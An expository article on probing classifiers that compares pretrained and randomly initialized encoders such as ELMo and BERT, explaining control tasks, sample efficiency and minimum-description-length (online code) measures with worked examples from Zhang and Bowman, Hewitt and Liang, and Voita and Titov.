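# Description length and sample efficiency as measures that separate pretrained from randomly initialized encoders

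## Probes, random encoders and the problem with final accuracy

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries about its input. A researcher feeds text to the network, records the vectors it computes, and trains a small classifier on them to predict some property, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier does well on text outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method in language research to two studies from 2015. Within a few years, researchers had noticed that the same classifiers often score nearly as well on untrained networks.

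That problem prompted two other measures. Sample efficiency is how few labelled examples the classifier needs to reach a given score. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the network's vectors. Both are meant to measure how easy a property is to extract, whereas final accuracy measures only how well the trained classifier extracts it.

### From a sentence to a label

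An encoder is a network that turns each word or sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. Much of the work on this problem used ELMo, an encoder from 2018 with three layers. The lowest, called layer 0 or the embedding layer, builds a vector for each word from its spelling alone, so "running" gets the same vector in every sentence. The two layers above it are LSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word and carry information from each word to the next. ELMo processes sentences in both directions, so its upper vectors for "running" depend on the words on either side. ELMo is a pretrained encoder because its developers trained it on a large body of text to predict words from their context. BERT, its better-known successor, has 12 or 24 layers and uses a different design, the transformer.

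*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) uses the example sentence "Soon she was running the office". Its correct tags are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, "-ing" verb, determiner, noun. To probe ELMo on it, a researcher runs the sentence through the encoder, picks a layer, and collects six vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The classifier, or probe, takes the vector *h* for "running" and computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*). The matrix *A* has one row for each of the 45 tags in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated news text. The softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts the most probable tag. The encoder is frozen, so training adjusts only *A* and *b*, using the roughly 950,000 labelled words in the treebank's usual training portion.

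This linear probe has about 46,000 adjustable numbers. A common alternative, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, has over a million, more than one for every labelled word, which gives it a lot of room to memorize. A probing score therefore depends on more than the encoder, which is why Belinkov writes probe performance as a function of the probe, the labelled data, the encoder and the data used to train the encoder.

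### The tasks

Part-of-speech tagging is the most common task in this literature. Zhang and Bowman added CCG supertagging, which gives each word a much more specific category that largely determines how it can combine with the words around it. The remaining tasks come from the edge probing suite, which *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced. An edge probe receives only the vectors inside one or two marked spans of a sentence, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the encoder.

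| Task | What the probe predicts | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Word class | "brand" → noun | 45 or 48 |
| CCG supertagging | How a word combines with its neighbours | "the" → NP/N (takes a noun on its right, gives a noun phrase) | 1,327 |
| Constituents | Type of phrase | "is a global brand" → verb phrase | 30 |
| Dependencies | Grammatical link between a word and its head | "Atmosphere" in "Atmosphere is always fun" → subject | 49 |
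| Entities | Kind of named thing | "Disney" → organization | 18 |
| Semantic roles | Part a phrase plays in an event | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" → the one pushing | 66 |
| Coreference | Whether two phrases mean the same thing | "Obama", "the former president" → yes | 2 |
| Relations | Real-world relation between two things | "burst", "pressure" → effect and cause | 19 |

The edge-probing label counts come from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), which reused most of the suite. The amount of training data varies greatly between tasks, with about 2.07 million labelled words for part of speech and 6,851 labelled pairs for relations.

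### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of labels the probe gets right on held-out text, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. A probe that correctly tags five of the six words in the office sentence has an accuracy of 83.3% and an error rate of 16.7%.

When accuracy is close to 100%, a difference between encoders looks smaller in accuracy than in error rate. Voita and Titov trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo and on a copy with randomized upper layers, and got accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7%. The error rates are 2.2% and 4.3%, or roughly 4,700 and 9,100 mistakes on the test set of 212,121 words, so pretraining the upper layers removed about half of the errors. Accuracy does show a difference between the encoders, but neither the two-point gain nor the halved error rate shows how hard it was for the probe to learn the task.

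Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the probe was. Log loss does, and it equals −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and 6.6 bits for 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to it. The log loss for a whole test set is the average per label. Suppose two probes always choose the right tag, but one gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but their log losses are 0.15 and 0.74 bits per label. A uniform guess over *K* labels has a log loss of log₂ *K* bits, which is 5.49 for 45 tags and exactly 1 for a yes-or-no task like coreference.

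The word-majority baseline, which needs no encoder, predicts for each word the label it most often had in the training data. If "flour" occurs ten times in training, nine times as a noun and once as a verb, the baseline will label every later "flour" a noun. If 18 of 20 occurrences in the test text are nouns, it scores 90% on that word. Charniak and colleagues showed in 1993 that such a "dumb" tagger is right about 90% of the time on English as a whole, which made the task look quite easy, according to Manning and Schütze's textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging*. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (2021), a chapter from another standard textbook, advises readers to compare every classifier with a baseline at least this good.

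On Zhang and Bowman's data, the word-majority baseline reaches 89.9% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.6% on CCG supertagging. Probes that beat the baseline can therefore differ by at most about 10 points on part-of-speech tagging, compared with about 28 on supertagging.

### Why researchers probe untrained encoders

Belinkov asks whether a probing score of 87.8 is high or low. The word-majority baseline estimates how much of the score knowledge of individual words could account for, but not how much comes from the encoder's architecture. Even an LSTM with random weights mixes some information about the neighbouring words into each vector. To measure the architecture's contribution, researchers train the same probe on a random encoder, which has the same architecture but some or all of its weights are random.

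We would hope that a probe on a randomly initialized encoder scores low, because the encoder has not learned any grammar from text. If the probe still tags words accurately, it must have learned the grammar from its own labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue that high probe accuracy could mean either that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. They note that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from an encoder that loses no information about the sentence. Hewitt's blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a network to recognize objects in a camera's photographs, which doesn't show that the camera learned to recognize objects.

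Random weights seldom destroy the information in a sentence. Each word still gets its own vector, which is arbitrary but identifies the word. A probe that sees "running" several hundred times with its correct label can learn to map that vector to the label. If traces of the previous word are present too, the probe can learn which combinations go with which labels. Zhang and Bowman proposed this explanation when their untrained LSTM came within about three points of their best pretrained encoder on part-of-speech tagging.

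In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an MLP probe for part of speech scored 97.0% on ELMo's second LSTM layer and 97.1% on an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's layer 0 vectors. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to encode nothing about parts of speech. The trained layers did better than the untrained LSTM when the same study asked probes to find each word's grammatical head. A simple (bilinear) probe scored 89.7% on ELMo's first LSTM layer, 84.5% on the second and 79.9% on the untrained LSTM. Accuracy is least informative for part of speech because the word itself nearly determines the answer.

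The problem extends beyond 2018-era networks and careless baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a pretrained BERT with 100 randomly reinitialized copies. In its sentiment test, on 1,000 film-review sentences, every pretrained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In its part-of-speech test, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The paper argues that this doesn't mean the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of that information is already in the word embeddings and random layers preserve it.

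### Three baselines that all pass as "random"

Papers use the word "random" for three quite different comparisons, and their results are not interchangeable.

Zhang and Bowman drew all the weights of their baseline LSTM, including the embeddings, from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, and set the biases to zero. The gap between this encoder and a pretrained one therefore covers everything that pretraining contributed, both in the word vectors and in the layers above them.

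**Trained embeddings under random upper layers.** Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which, roughly speaking, rotate vectors without stretching them. Voita and Titov used the same construction, so the encoder behind their 95.7% still has word vectors trained on a billion words of text. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM also uses trained embeddings. The gap between this kind of baseline and the pretrained encoder therefore reflects only the pretraining of the layers that handle context. Tenney and colleagues found that the random layers improved on layer 0 alone, but that learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full encoder's improvement.

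Another test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much information the embeddings can carry by themselves. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%. A researcher using only a fully random baseline would have credited all of this geographic information to the model as a whole, and could not have told that much of it was in layer 0, the embeddings.

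*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) also uses a hybrid baseline, keeping the transformer layers random but training the word embeddings on the probing task. It trains the pretrained model's embeddings on the task too, so the two models differ only in whether their transformer weights are random or pretrained.

Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the trained encoder but replaces the labels with random ones. It assigns a random tag to each word type (a distinct word, as opposed to one occurrence of it). If "running" gets the tag "determiner", then every "running" in the corpus counts as a determiner, whatever the sentence. No encoder can have learned these tags in advance, and no grammatical rule helps predict them, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

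Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was only 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorizing random tags. Selectivity also helps explain the case where the random encoder scored higher. The MLP's selectivity was 8.8 on ELMo's second layer and 1.6 on the untrained LSTM, which suggests that the probe relied much more on word identity to reach similar accuracy with the untrained LSTM.

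It matters that each word type keeps the same random tag. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on random labels for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model answering multiple-choice questions, and these probes predicted its final answer no better than chance. That is reassuring about those probes, but the test differs from one in which the same word appears hundreds of times with the same label.

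Control tasks have become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents them as the way to check a probe's accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task almost perfectly. The table returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is unseen. If 3% of test words are unseen and the most common tag is wrong for 85% of those, the table scores 97.45%. Pimentel and colleagues argue that such a trivial task looks little like natural language.

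*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, swapping in a random model should leave it unchanged, but in the paper's experiments it dropped substantially under all three probing methods. Hewitt and Liang's earlier figures also suggested that control accuracy depends on the encoder, though theirs was higher with the untrained one. Their linear probe's control accuracy works out at 65.2% on ELMo's second layer and 75.7% on an untrained LSTM with trained embeddings, which made words easy to identify. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the encoder, as accuracy does.

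In most of these comparisons, researchers train the probe on all the available labels and measure its accuracy once, at the end. If that final accuracy does not separate pretrained encoders from random ones well, they need a different measure.

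## The view that labelled examples are the right measure

Zhang and Bowman found that giving the probe fewer labels separates pretrained encoders from random ones. If pretraining has already grouped words by part of speech, the probe only has to learn which tag goes with each group, and a few examples are enough. If the encoder is random, the probe has to learn the grouping as well. With a million labelled words, the probes on both encoders can learn the task and their final scores are similar, but with ten thousand, only the probe on the pretrained encoder can.

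Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) made a more general case for judging models this way in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*. They imagine one model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving, and another that needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. The second model ends with higher accuracy, but they think the first has arguably learned in the more desirable way, because it must have started with more knowledge.

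### Zhang and Bowman's experiment

Zhang and Bowman compared pretraining tasks to find which one teaches an LSTM the most syntax, keeping the architecture and the kind of text as constant as they could. A language model learns to predict the next word. A translation model turns English sentences into German, a skip-thought model predicts the sentences around the current one, and an autoencoder reproduces the sentence it has just read. The encoders trained on between 1 and 63 million sentences, except for translation, which had only 5 million sentence pairs available. Two untrained LSTMs with different random weights served as the baseline.

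The best encoder was a bidirectional language model, which joins the vectors of two models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards. Even when pretrained on only 1 million sentences, it outperformed translation encoders trained on 5 million.

Zhang and Bowman then froze every encoder and trained MLP probes for part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging on all the labelled sentences, on a random 10% of them, and on a random 1% (about 9,500 labelled words). The table gives the accuracies (%) for one of the random LSTMs and for the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The other random LSTM's accuracies were all within 1.1 points of the first's.

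| Task, share of labels | Word-majority baseline | Random LSTM, embedding layer | Random LSTM, first upper layer | Language model, embedding layer | Language model, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| CCG, 100% | 71.6 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 93.1 |
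| CCG, 10% | 68.3 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 70.7 | 90.1 |
| CCG, 1% | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 83.9 |

When the labelled examples are reduced from 100% to 1%, the language model loses 2.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and the first upper layer of the random LSTM loses 19.2. With 1% of the examples, the random LSTM does worse than the word-majority baseline.

This comparison measures each probe's accuracy at a fixed amount of data. One can also fix the accuracy and measure how much data each probe needs. Zhang and Bowman don't do this, but their figures suggest a difference of roughly a hundredfold. On part of speech, the language model with 1% of the labels (94.8%) beats the random LSTM with all of them (93.7%). On CCG it falls just short, at 83.9% against 85.4%. A straight line between its scores at 1% and 10%, drawn on a logarithmic scale, reaches 85.4% at about 1.7% of the labels, which is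 nearly sixty times fewer than the random LSTM needs. These figures are rough because each curve has only three points.

Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed but requires a lot of unlabelled text, though less than 63 million sentences. With 1% of the labels, the bidirectional model trained on 1 million sentences scored 93.8% on part-of-speech tagging, the same score that the better of the two random LSTMs reached with all the labels.

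Part of the gap comes from the word vectors rather than from grammar in context, because the baseline's word vectors are random too. With all the labels, trained and random embeddings score within half a point of each other on both tasks. With 1% of the labels, trained embeddings alone reach 89.7% on part of speech and random ones 79.1%, probably because a small sample leaves out many words. A trained vector tends to lie near the vectors of similar words, which helps the probe tag words missing from the sample, while a random vector gives it no such information. This 10.6-point difference is about two-thirds of the full 15.7-point gap between the best layers of the two encoders. On CCG, where the right tag depends much more on the rest of the sentence, the embeddings account for only a little over a third of the gap. The CCG results are therefore better evidence that the upper layers learned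 something.

### Memorized word combinations

Zhang and Bowman's memorization hypothesis explains why a random LSTM does so well with plenty of labels and so badly with few. Memorized word combinations help the probe only when the test text repeats them, and a sample of 9,500 words contains few combinations to memorize.

One pattern in the table fits this account well. With all the labels, the first upper layer of the random LSTM beats its embedding layer by 3.5 points on part of speech, so the traces of neighbouring words help. With 1% of the labels, it is 4.6 points worse. Combinations of words recur much less often than single words, and a probe trained on too few examples of them probably gets little from the neighbours except noise added to the signal from the word itself.

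Zhang and Bowman tested the hypothesis by training a different probe to predict, from the vector for one word, the word a fixed number of steps away. In "I love NLP", it might predict "I" from the vector for "NLP". The possible answers were the thousand or so words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus. The random LSTMs beat every trained encoder on this task. Their first layer was better for recovering immediate neighbours, and their second was generally better for more distant words.

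A random LSTM therefore contains the information needed to memorize word combinations, in a more accessible form than a trained one does. The result also rules out the explanation that the language model leads in tagging only because it encodes which words are nearby. If that were the reason, the random LSTM should have won at tagging too. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained encoders capture real syntactic features beyond word identity.

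The test doesn't show that the tagging probe on the random LSTM uses the neighbours' identities, because the two probes are separate classifiers and one may not use information that the other recovers. The test also leaves out words that occur more than 1,000 times, such as "the" and "of", which provide a lot of information about the next word. A more direct test would compare tagging accuracy on items that the probe could have memorized with accuracy on items that it couldn't. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) took a step towards this by removing memorizable items from the test data.

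Something similar happens in transformers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes on language models before any pretraining, and the probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three families of number tasks. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56. The training and test data shared individual numbers but no pairs of numbers, so a probe could do well by learning a value for each number. The paper therefore does not treat the high scores as evidence that the model encodes the comparison between numbers.

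### Turning a learning curve into a score

A learning curve is awkward to compare across many encoders and tasks, so several groups have boiled it down to a number.

Yogatama and colleagues used the online codelength, which adds up the model's loss on each new block of examples as its training set grows, so that early mistakes count as much as late ones. They note that it is related to the area under the learning curve. Their clearest case is SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages. Extra training on other language tasks, including question answering, raised BERT's final F1 (a score for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones) only from 86.5 to 87.1, but cut the codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 thousand bits.

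Yogatama and colleagues point out that much of that saving arises because the extra training also prepared BERT's output layer, so the model could answer SQuAD questions with an F1 of 62.9 before it had seen any SQuAD examples. They scored BERT without the extra training as if it guessed uniformly on the whole first block of 10,000 examples. They also warn of a "catch-up phenomenon", where a model's early mistakes still count against it even if it later draws level. A supporter of sample efficiency may want those mistakes to count, but the total then mixes slow learning with poor final performance.

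Their experiments also differ from probing because they trained the encoders along with the output layers. They trained a transformer like BERT from scratch on SQuAD, and it reached an F1 of only 14.9. But all of its weights were trained, so this result doesn't show how well a frozen random encoder would do.

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, stayed closer to probing. For most of their reasoning tasks they froze the encoder and trained only a small network on top, usually with seven training sets of 62 to 4,000 examples. For each learning curve they reported the highest accuracy (MAX) and an average accuracy that gives the most weight to the smallest training sets (WS). They favour the small sets because performance on them reflects what the model encoded before this training began.

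In Talmor and colleagues' age-comparison task, the model fills in "younger" or "older" in a sentence about two people's ages. RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT both reach a MAX of 100%. Their WS scores are 98 and 82, so RoBERTa needed almost no training on the task and BERT needed a fair amount. The baseline, which uses fixed word vectors in place of a language model, has a MAX of 79% and a WS of 58. On another task, choosing between words such as "never" and "often", the baseline matches the language models on both scores, and Talmor and colleagues conclude that the models learned this task mostly from the labelled examples. Unlike a random encoder, however, the baseline has no layers that mix the words, so it can't show how much the architecture contributes.

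A third way is to fit a formula to the curve. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 pretrained language models with 32 to 1 million labels, on tasks such as telling true statements from false ones. They measured the error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so a probe that has learned nothing has an error of 0.5. For a given model, they describe the error after *D* labels as

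*E*(*D*) = *E*∞ + (0.5 − *E*∞) · *D*₀ / (*D* + *D*₀)

where *E*∞ is the level at which the error settles, and *D*₀ is the number of labels at which the probe has covered half the distance from chance to that level. On true and false statements, *D*₀ was 8,200 for the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion).

This formula is useful because it separates the speed of learning from the final result, which an average over the curve cannot do. But *D*₀ corresponds to a different error for each model. The small model's error settles at about 0.18 and the large one's at about 0.056, so halfway is an error of 0.34 for the small model and 0.28 for the large one. To find how many labels pretraining saves, one still has to pick an error level and compare how many labels each model needs to reach it.

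### Current language models

Label curves for current models are now common, but none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include a randomly initialized copy of the model. A typical example is *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which trains probes to predict whether a model needs to call a tool. Across six Qwen3 and Llama models, the probes reach an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels and 0.89 to 0.96 with all 900. The paper takes this as a sign that the information is easy to extract. That may well be right, but a probe on an untrained Qwen3 might also score fairly well with 90 labels if particular words in the request predict the answer. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the efficiency comes from pretraining.

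Comparisons between small and large pretrained models don't show whether pretrained encoders need fewer labelled examples than random ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that probes on larger models often need fewer positive examples, with exceptions, and Wu and Wei found the same trend over a much wider range of labels. Wu and Wei built their datasets from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, because on many public datasets a probe can predict the label from the words alone. A random encoder would probably do well on those public datasets too.

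Researchers have tested random copies of recent models, but without varying the amount of data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) randomized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for all four probes on the pretrained model. Reducing the number of labels is unnecessary on a task like this because the final score already separates the two encoders completely. The hundredfold saving has therefore been shown only for LSTMs from 2018, on two tagging tasks. The same mechanism could easily produce a similar saving in a current transformer on tasks where single words mostly determine the answer, but nobody seems to have measured it.

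### How much data is little data?

A weakness of this measure is that somebody has to choose what fraction of the labels to use. On part of speech, Zhang and Bowman's language model leads the best layer of the random LSTM by 3.2 points with all the labels, 5.6 with 10% and 15.7 with 1%. All three measurements are correct, and the experiment gives no reason to treat any one of them as the true size of what pretraining contributed. A researcher who wants a bigger gap can use fewer labels, but only up to a point, because with no labels every probe would perform at chance and the gap would close. Wu and Wei's curves all start near chance.

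The change in the gap between the language model and the random LSTM also depends on whether it is measured in accuracy points or as a ratio of errors. On CCG, the accuracy gap grows from 7.7 points with all the labels to 23.0 with 1% of them. But the error ratio hardly changes, since the random LSTM makes 2.1 times as many errors as the language model with all the labels and 2.4 times as many with 1%. On part of speech, the ratio does grow, from 2.0 to 4.0.

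Which encoder scores higher sometimes depends on the fraction of labels used. With all the labels, the random LSTM scores 93.7% on part-of-speech tagging and the best autoencoder 93.1%. With 1% of the labels, the same autoencoder scores 82.3% and the random LSTM 79.1%. Zhang and Bowman conclude that autoencoders learn some structure that helps when labels are scarce, but no rich syntactic features. This interpretation is sensible, and reaching it requires the results at both fractions.

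*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) provides evidence against any general rule that pretraining helps more when labels are scarce. The study trained linear probes on six pretrained models of electrical brain recordings and on randomly initialized copies of them, using 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the labels from three datasets. With all the labels, the pretrained model was ahead in 11 of the 18 comparisons, but its lead was larger at 10% in only two of those 11. One model, EEGPT, trailed its random copy at every fraction on all three datasets. The data are noisy, since the smallest dataset has only 347 training examples and two draws of random weights differed by 0.030 on average, which is more than many of the gaps. These models also seem to have gained much less from pretraining than language models do.

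Defenders of the measure can answer that it doesn't have to rely on a single fraction. Talmor and colleagues average over the whole curve and give a reason for their weights. An equal average of Zhang and Bowman's three part-of-speech scores puts the language model about 8 points ahead of the random LSTM, and weights of 3, 2 and 1 in favour of the smaller samples put it about 10 points ahead. The size of the lead depends on the weights, but the language model is ahead under any weighting because it scores higher at every fraction. That is enough to support the claim that pretraining taught the encoder something useful for tagging.

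It is not enough for a claim about how much, and a weighting towards small samples can even hide a difference. In one of Talmor and colleagues' tasks, the model has to find an object with two given properties. RoBERTa-large beats the baseline by 38 points on MAX (87 against 49) and by only 10 on WS (49 against 39), since it needed a good many examples before it got going. (In this task they trained the whole network, so slow learning may say less about the original representations.)

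The other option is to compare how many labels each encoder needs to reach a fixed accuracy, as in the hundredfold figure. This requires choosing a target accuracy instead of a fraction of the labels. At a target of 90% on part of speech, the random LSTM needs somewhat under 10% of the labels and the language model less than 1%. The random LSTM doesn't reach 95% even with all the available labels, so at that target the saving in labels has no finite value. A later proposal, ε sample complexity, makes the target an explicit part of the measure. Yogatama and colleagues' codelength requires neither a target nor a chosen fraction, because it counts the errors made at every stage of the learning curve.

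## How description length is computed

The codelength that Yogatama and colleagues used comes from data compression theory and is much older than probing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, trace it to Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, and to A. P. Dawid, who in 1984 developed the idea of predicting each new observation from the earlier ones. Rissanen's principle holds that the best model of a dataset gives the shortest message containing both the model and the data. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the length of such messages for deep networks, and Voita and Titov adapted the method to probes.

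Description length is usually explained with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of words, the encoder's vector for each word, and the correct labels. Bob has the same vectors in the same order but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Researchers calculate how long her message would be without sending it.

### From probabilities to bits

If Alice and Bob know nothing about the labels, each one takes log₂ *K* bits to send, where *K* is the number of possible labels. The Penn Treebank's training portion has 950,000 words and 45 possible tags, so this uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits.

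Alice can do better by giving common labels shorter codewords. Suppose there are only three tags, and half the words are nouns, a quarter verbs and a quarter adjectives. She can send "0" for a noun, "10" for a verb and "11" for an adjective. Bob can read "01011" in only one way, as noun, verb, adjective, because no codeword is the beginning of another.

Short codewords are in limited supply. Once "0" stands for a noun, every other codeword must start with "1", so "0" uses up half of the possibilities. In general, a codeword of *L* bits uses up a share of 2^−*L*, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. This is the Kraft inequality, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses to treat code lengths as probabilities. A label with probability *p* gets a share of *p* and so a codeword of −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for nouns and 2 bits each for verbs and adjectives.

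The probabilities can change from word to word. If Alice and Bob both have the same probe, they can run it on the vector for "running" and build a codebook from its output. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, that tag costs Alice 0.15 bits. She can't send a fraction of a bit, but she can encode the whole sequence together, and Blier and Ollivier note that rounding then adds at most one bit to the entire message. The length for *n* labels *y* and vectors *x* is

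*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

This is the log loss from the first section, summed over all the labels instead of averaged. Alice's average code length per label is shortest when the probe's probabilities match the true ones. That minimum is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty that remains about the label once Bob knows the vector.

### Why the probe has to be paid for

So far we have assumed that Bob already has the probe, but Alice trained it on labels he doesn't have. If sending the probe didn't count toward the message length, her best choice would be a probe that had memorized every label. The message would then shrink to almost nothing, because all the information would be in the probe's weights.

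Blier and Ollivier show why this can't be a real saving. Large networks can fit completely random labels on their training images, yet random labels are almost impossible to compress. For 1,600 coin flips, their result gives a chance of over 99.9% that any coding scheme fixed beforehand will need at least 1,589 bits. Whatever a memorizing probe saves on the labels therefore has to come back as the cost of its weights. (The random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task are easier to compress, because once Bob has seen the tag for "running", a good enough probe can send the later ones cheaply.)

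In a two-part code, Alice sends the probe's weights first and then the labels. At the standard precision of 32 bits per weight, the MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units would take about 34 million bits, more than six times the length of the uniform code for all the labels. Writing out every weight is also wasteful, since different weights can give identical predictions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as that of the shortest hypothesis that produces it, but nobody knows how to find the shortest one for a neural network. The two codes used in probing avoid sending every weight at full precision. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights, and in the variational code, she sends them with only as much precision as they need.

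### The online code

Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure, a random seed, and a list of boundaries *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₛ = *n* that divide the labels into blocks.

1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those *t*₁ labels. Since they use the same seed and procedure, they get the same probe.
3. Alice sends the next block, up to *t*₂, using that probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
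4. Both train a new probe on all *t*₂ labels, Alice uses it to send the block up to *t*₃, and so on until Bob has everything.

The total is

*L*(online) = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their vectors)

where *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* labels and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. Alice never sends a weight, because Bob can train each probe himself from the labels he already has. She pays for the probe indirectly, through the high cost of the labels she sends while it is still bad at predicting them.

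Voita and Titov put the first of their 11 boundaries at 0.1% of the data and roughly double it each time, so that the tenth is at 50% and the last at 100%. This takes ten probes, the last of them trained on half the labels and used to encode the other half. The ten training sets add up to almost exactly 100% of the data, so if every probe makes the same number of passes, training all ten takes about as much compute as training one ordinary probe on the full dataset.

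On a graph with the number of labels on the horizontal axis and the loss per label on the vertical axis, each block is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in it and whose height is the average loss on them. The rectangles form a staircase, and the codelength is the area under it. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) treats the staircase as an approximation to the smooth curve produced by retraining after every label. The staircase usually lies above that curve because the probe can't improve in the middle of a block.

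The horizontal axis counts labels on a linear scale, so the region where Zhang and Bowman got their clearest results, with 1% of the labels, takes up only the first 1% of the width. The last block in Voita and Titov's schedule takes up half of the width, and by then a random encoder's probe has already trained on half of the data.

### Two invented encoders

In this invented example, there are 1,600 yes-or-no labels, with boundaries at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The property is easy to learn from encoder A and hard to learn from encoder B, but the probes end up equally good given enough labels.

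| Labels sent | How many | Loss per label, A | Bits, A | Loss per label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (uniform code) | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.55 | 110 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.22 | 88 | 0.35 | 140 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.22 | 176 |
| Total | 1,600 | | 428 | | 606 |

A probe trained on all 1,600 labels has a loss of 0.20 bits on new examples with either encoder, so final loss does not distinguish the two. However, B's codelength is 1.4 times A's. The uniform code takes 1,600 bits, which gives a compression of 3.7 for A and 2.6 for B.

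Encoder B's codelength is only 40% longer than encoder A's, but the probe needs up to four times as many labels with B to reach a loss of 0.25. With encoder A, it reaches that loss after 200 labels. With encoder B, its loss is 0.35 after 400 labels and is below 0.25 only at the next measurement, after 800.

### Label cost and learning cost

Even if Bob had the final probe from the beginning, Alice would still have to send 0.20 bits per label, or 320 bits in all, which is most of each message. Subtracting these bits from the totals leaves 108 bits for A and 286 for B, a ratio of 2.6. Alice sends these extra bits because the probe hasn't yet learned the task. The totals understate the gap in sample efficiency because they include the same 320 bits for both encoders.

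This problem grows with the amount of data. If another 14,400 labels were added and both probes stayed at 0.20 bits per label, the totals would grow to 3,308 and 3,486 bits, only 5% apart, while the learning costs would still be 108 and 286. Statistical theory predicts the same pattern for simple, well-behaved models. Blier and Ollivier give the classical result that the codelength is about *nH* + (*d*/2) log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of labels, *H* is the irreducible loss per label, and *d* is the number of adjustable parameters. Doubling the data doubles the first term but adds only *d*/2 bits to the second. Neural networks don't meet the assumptions behind this formula, but their label cost also grows in proportion to the data.

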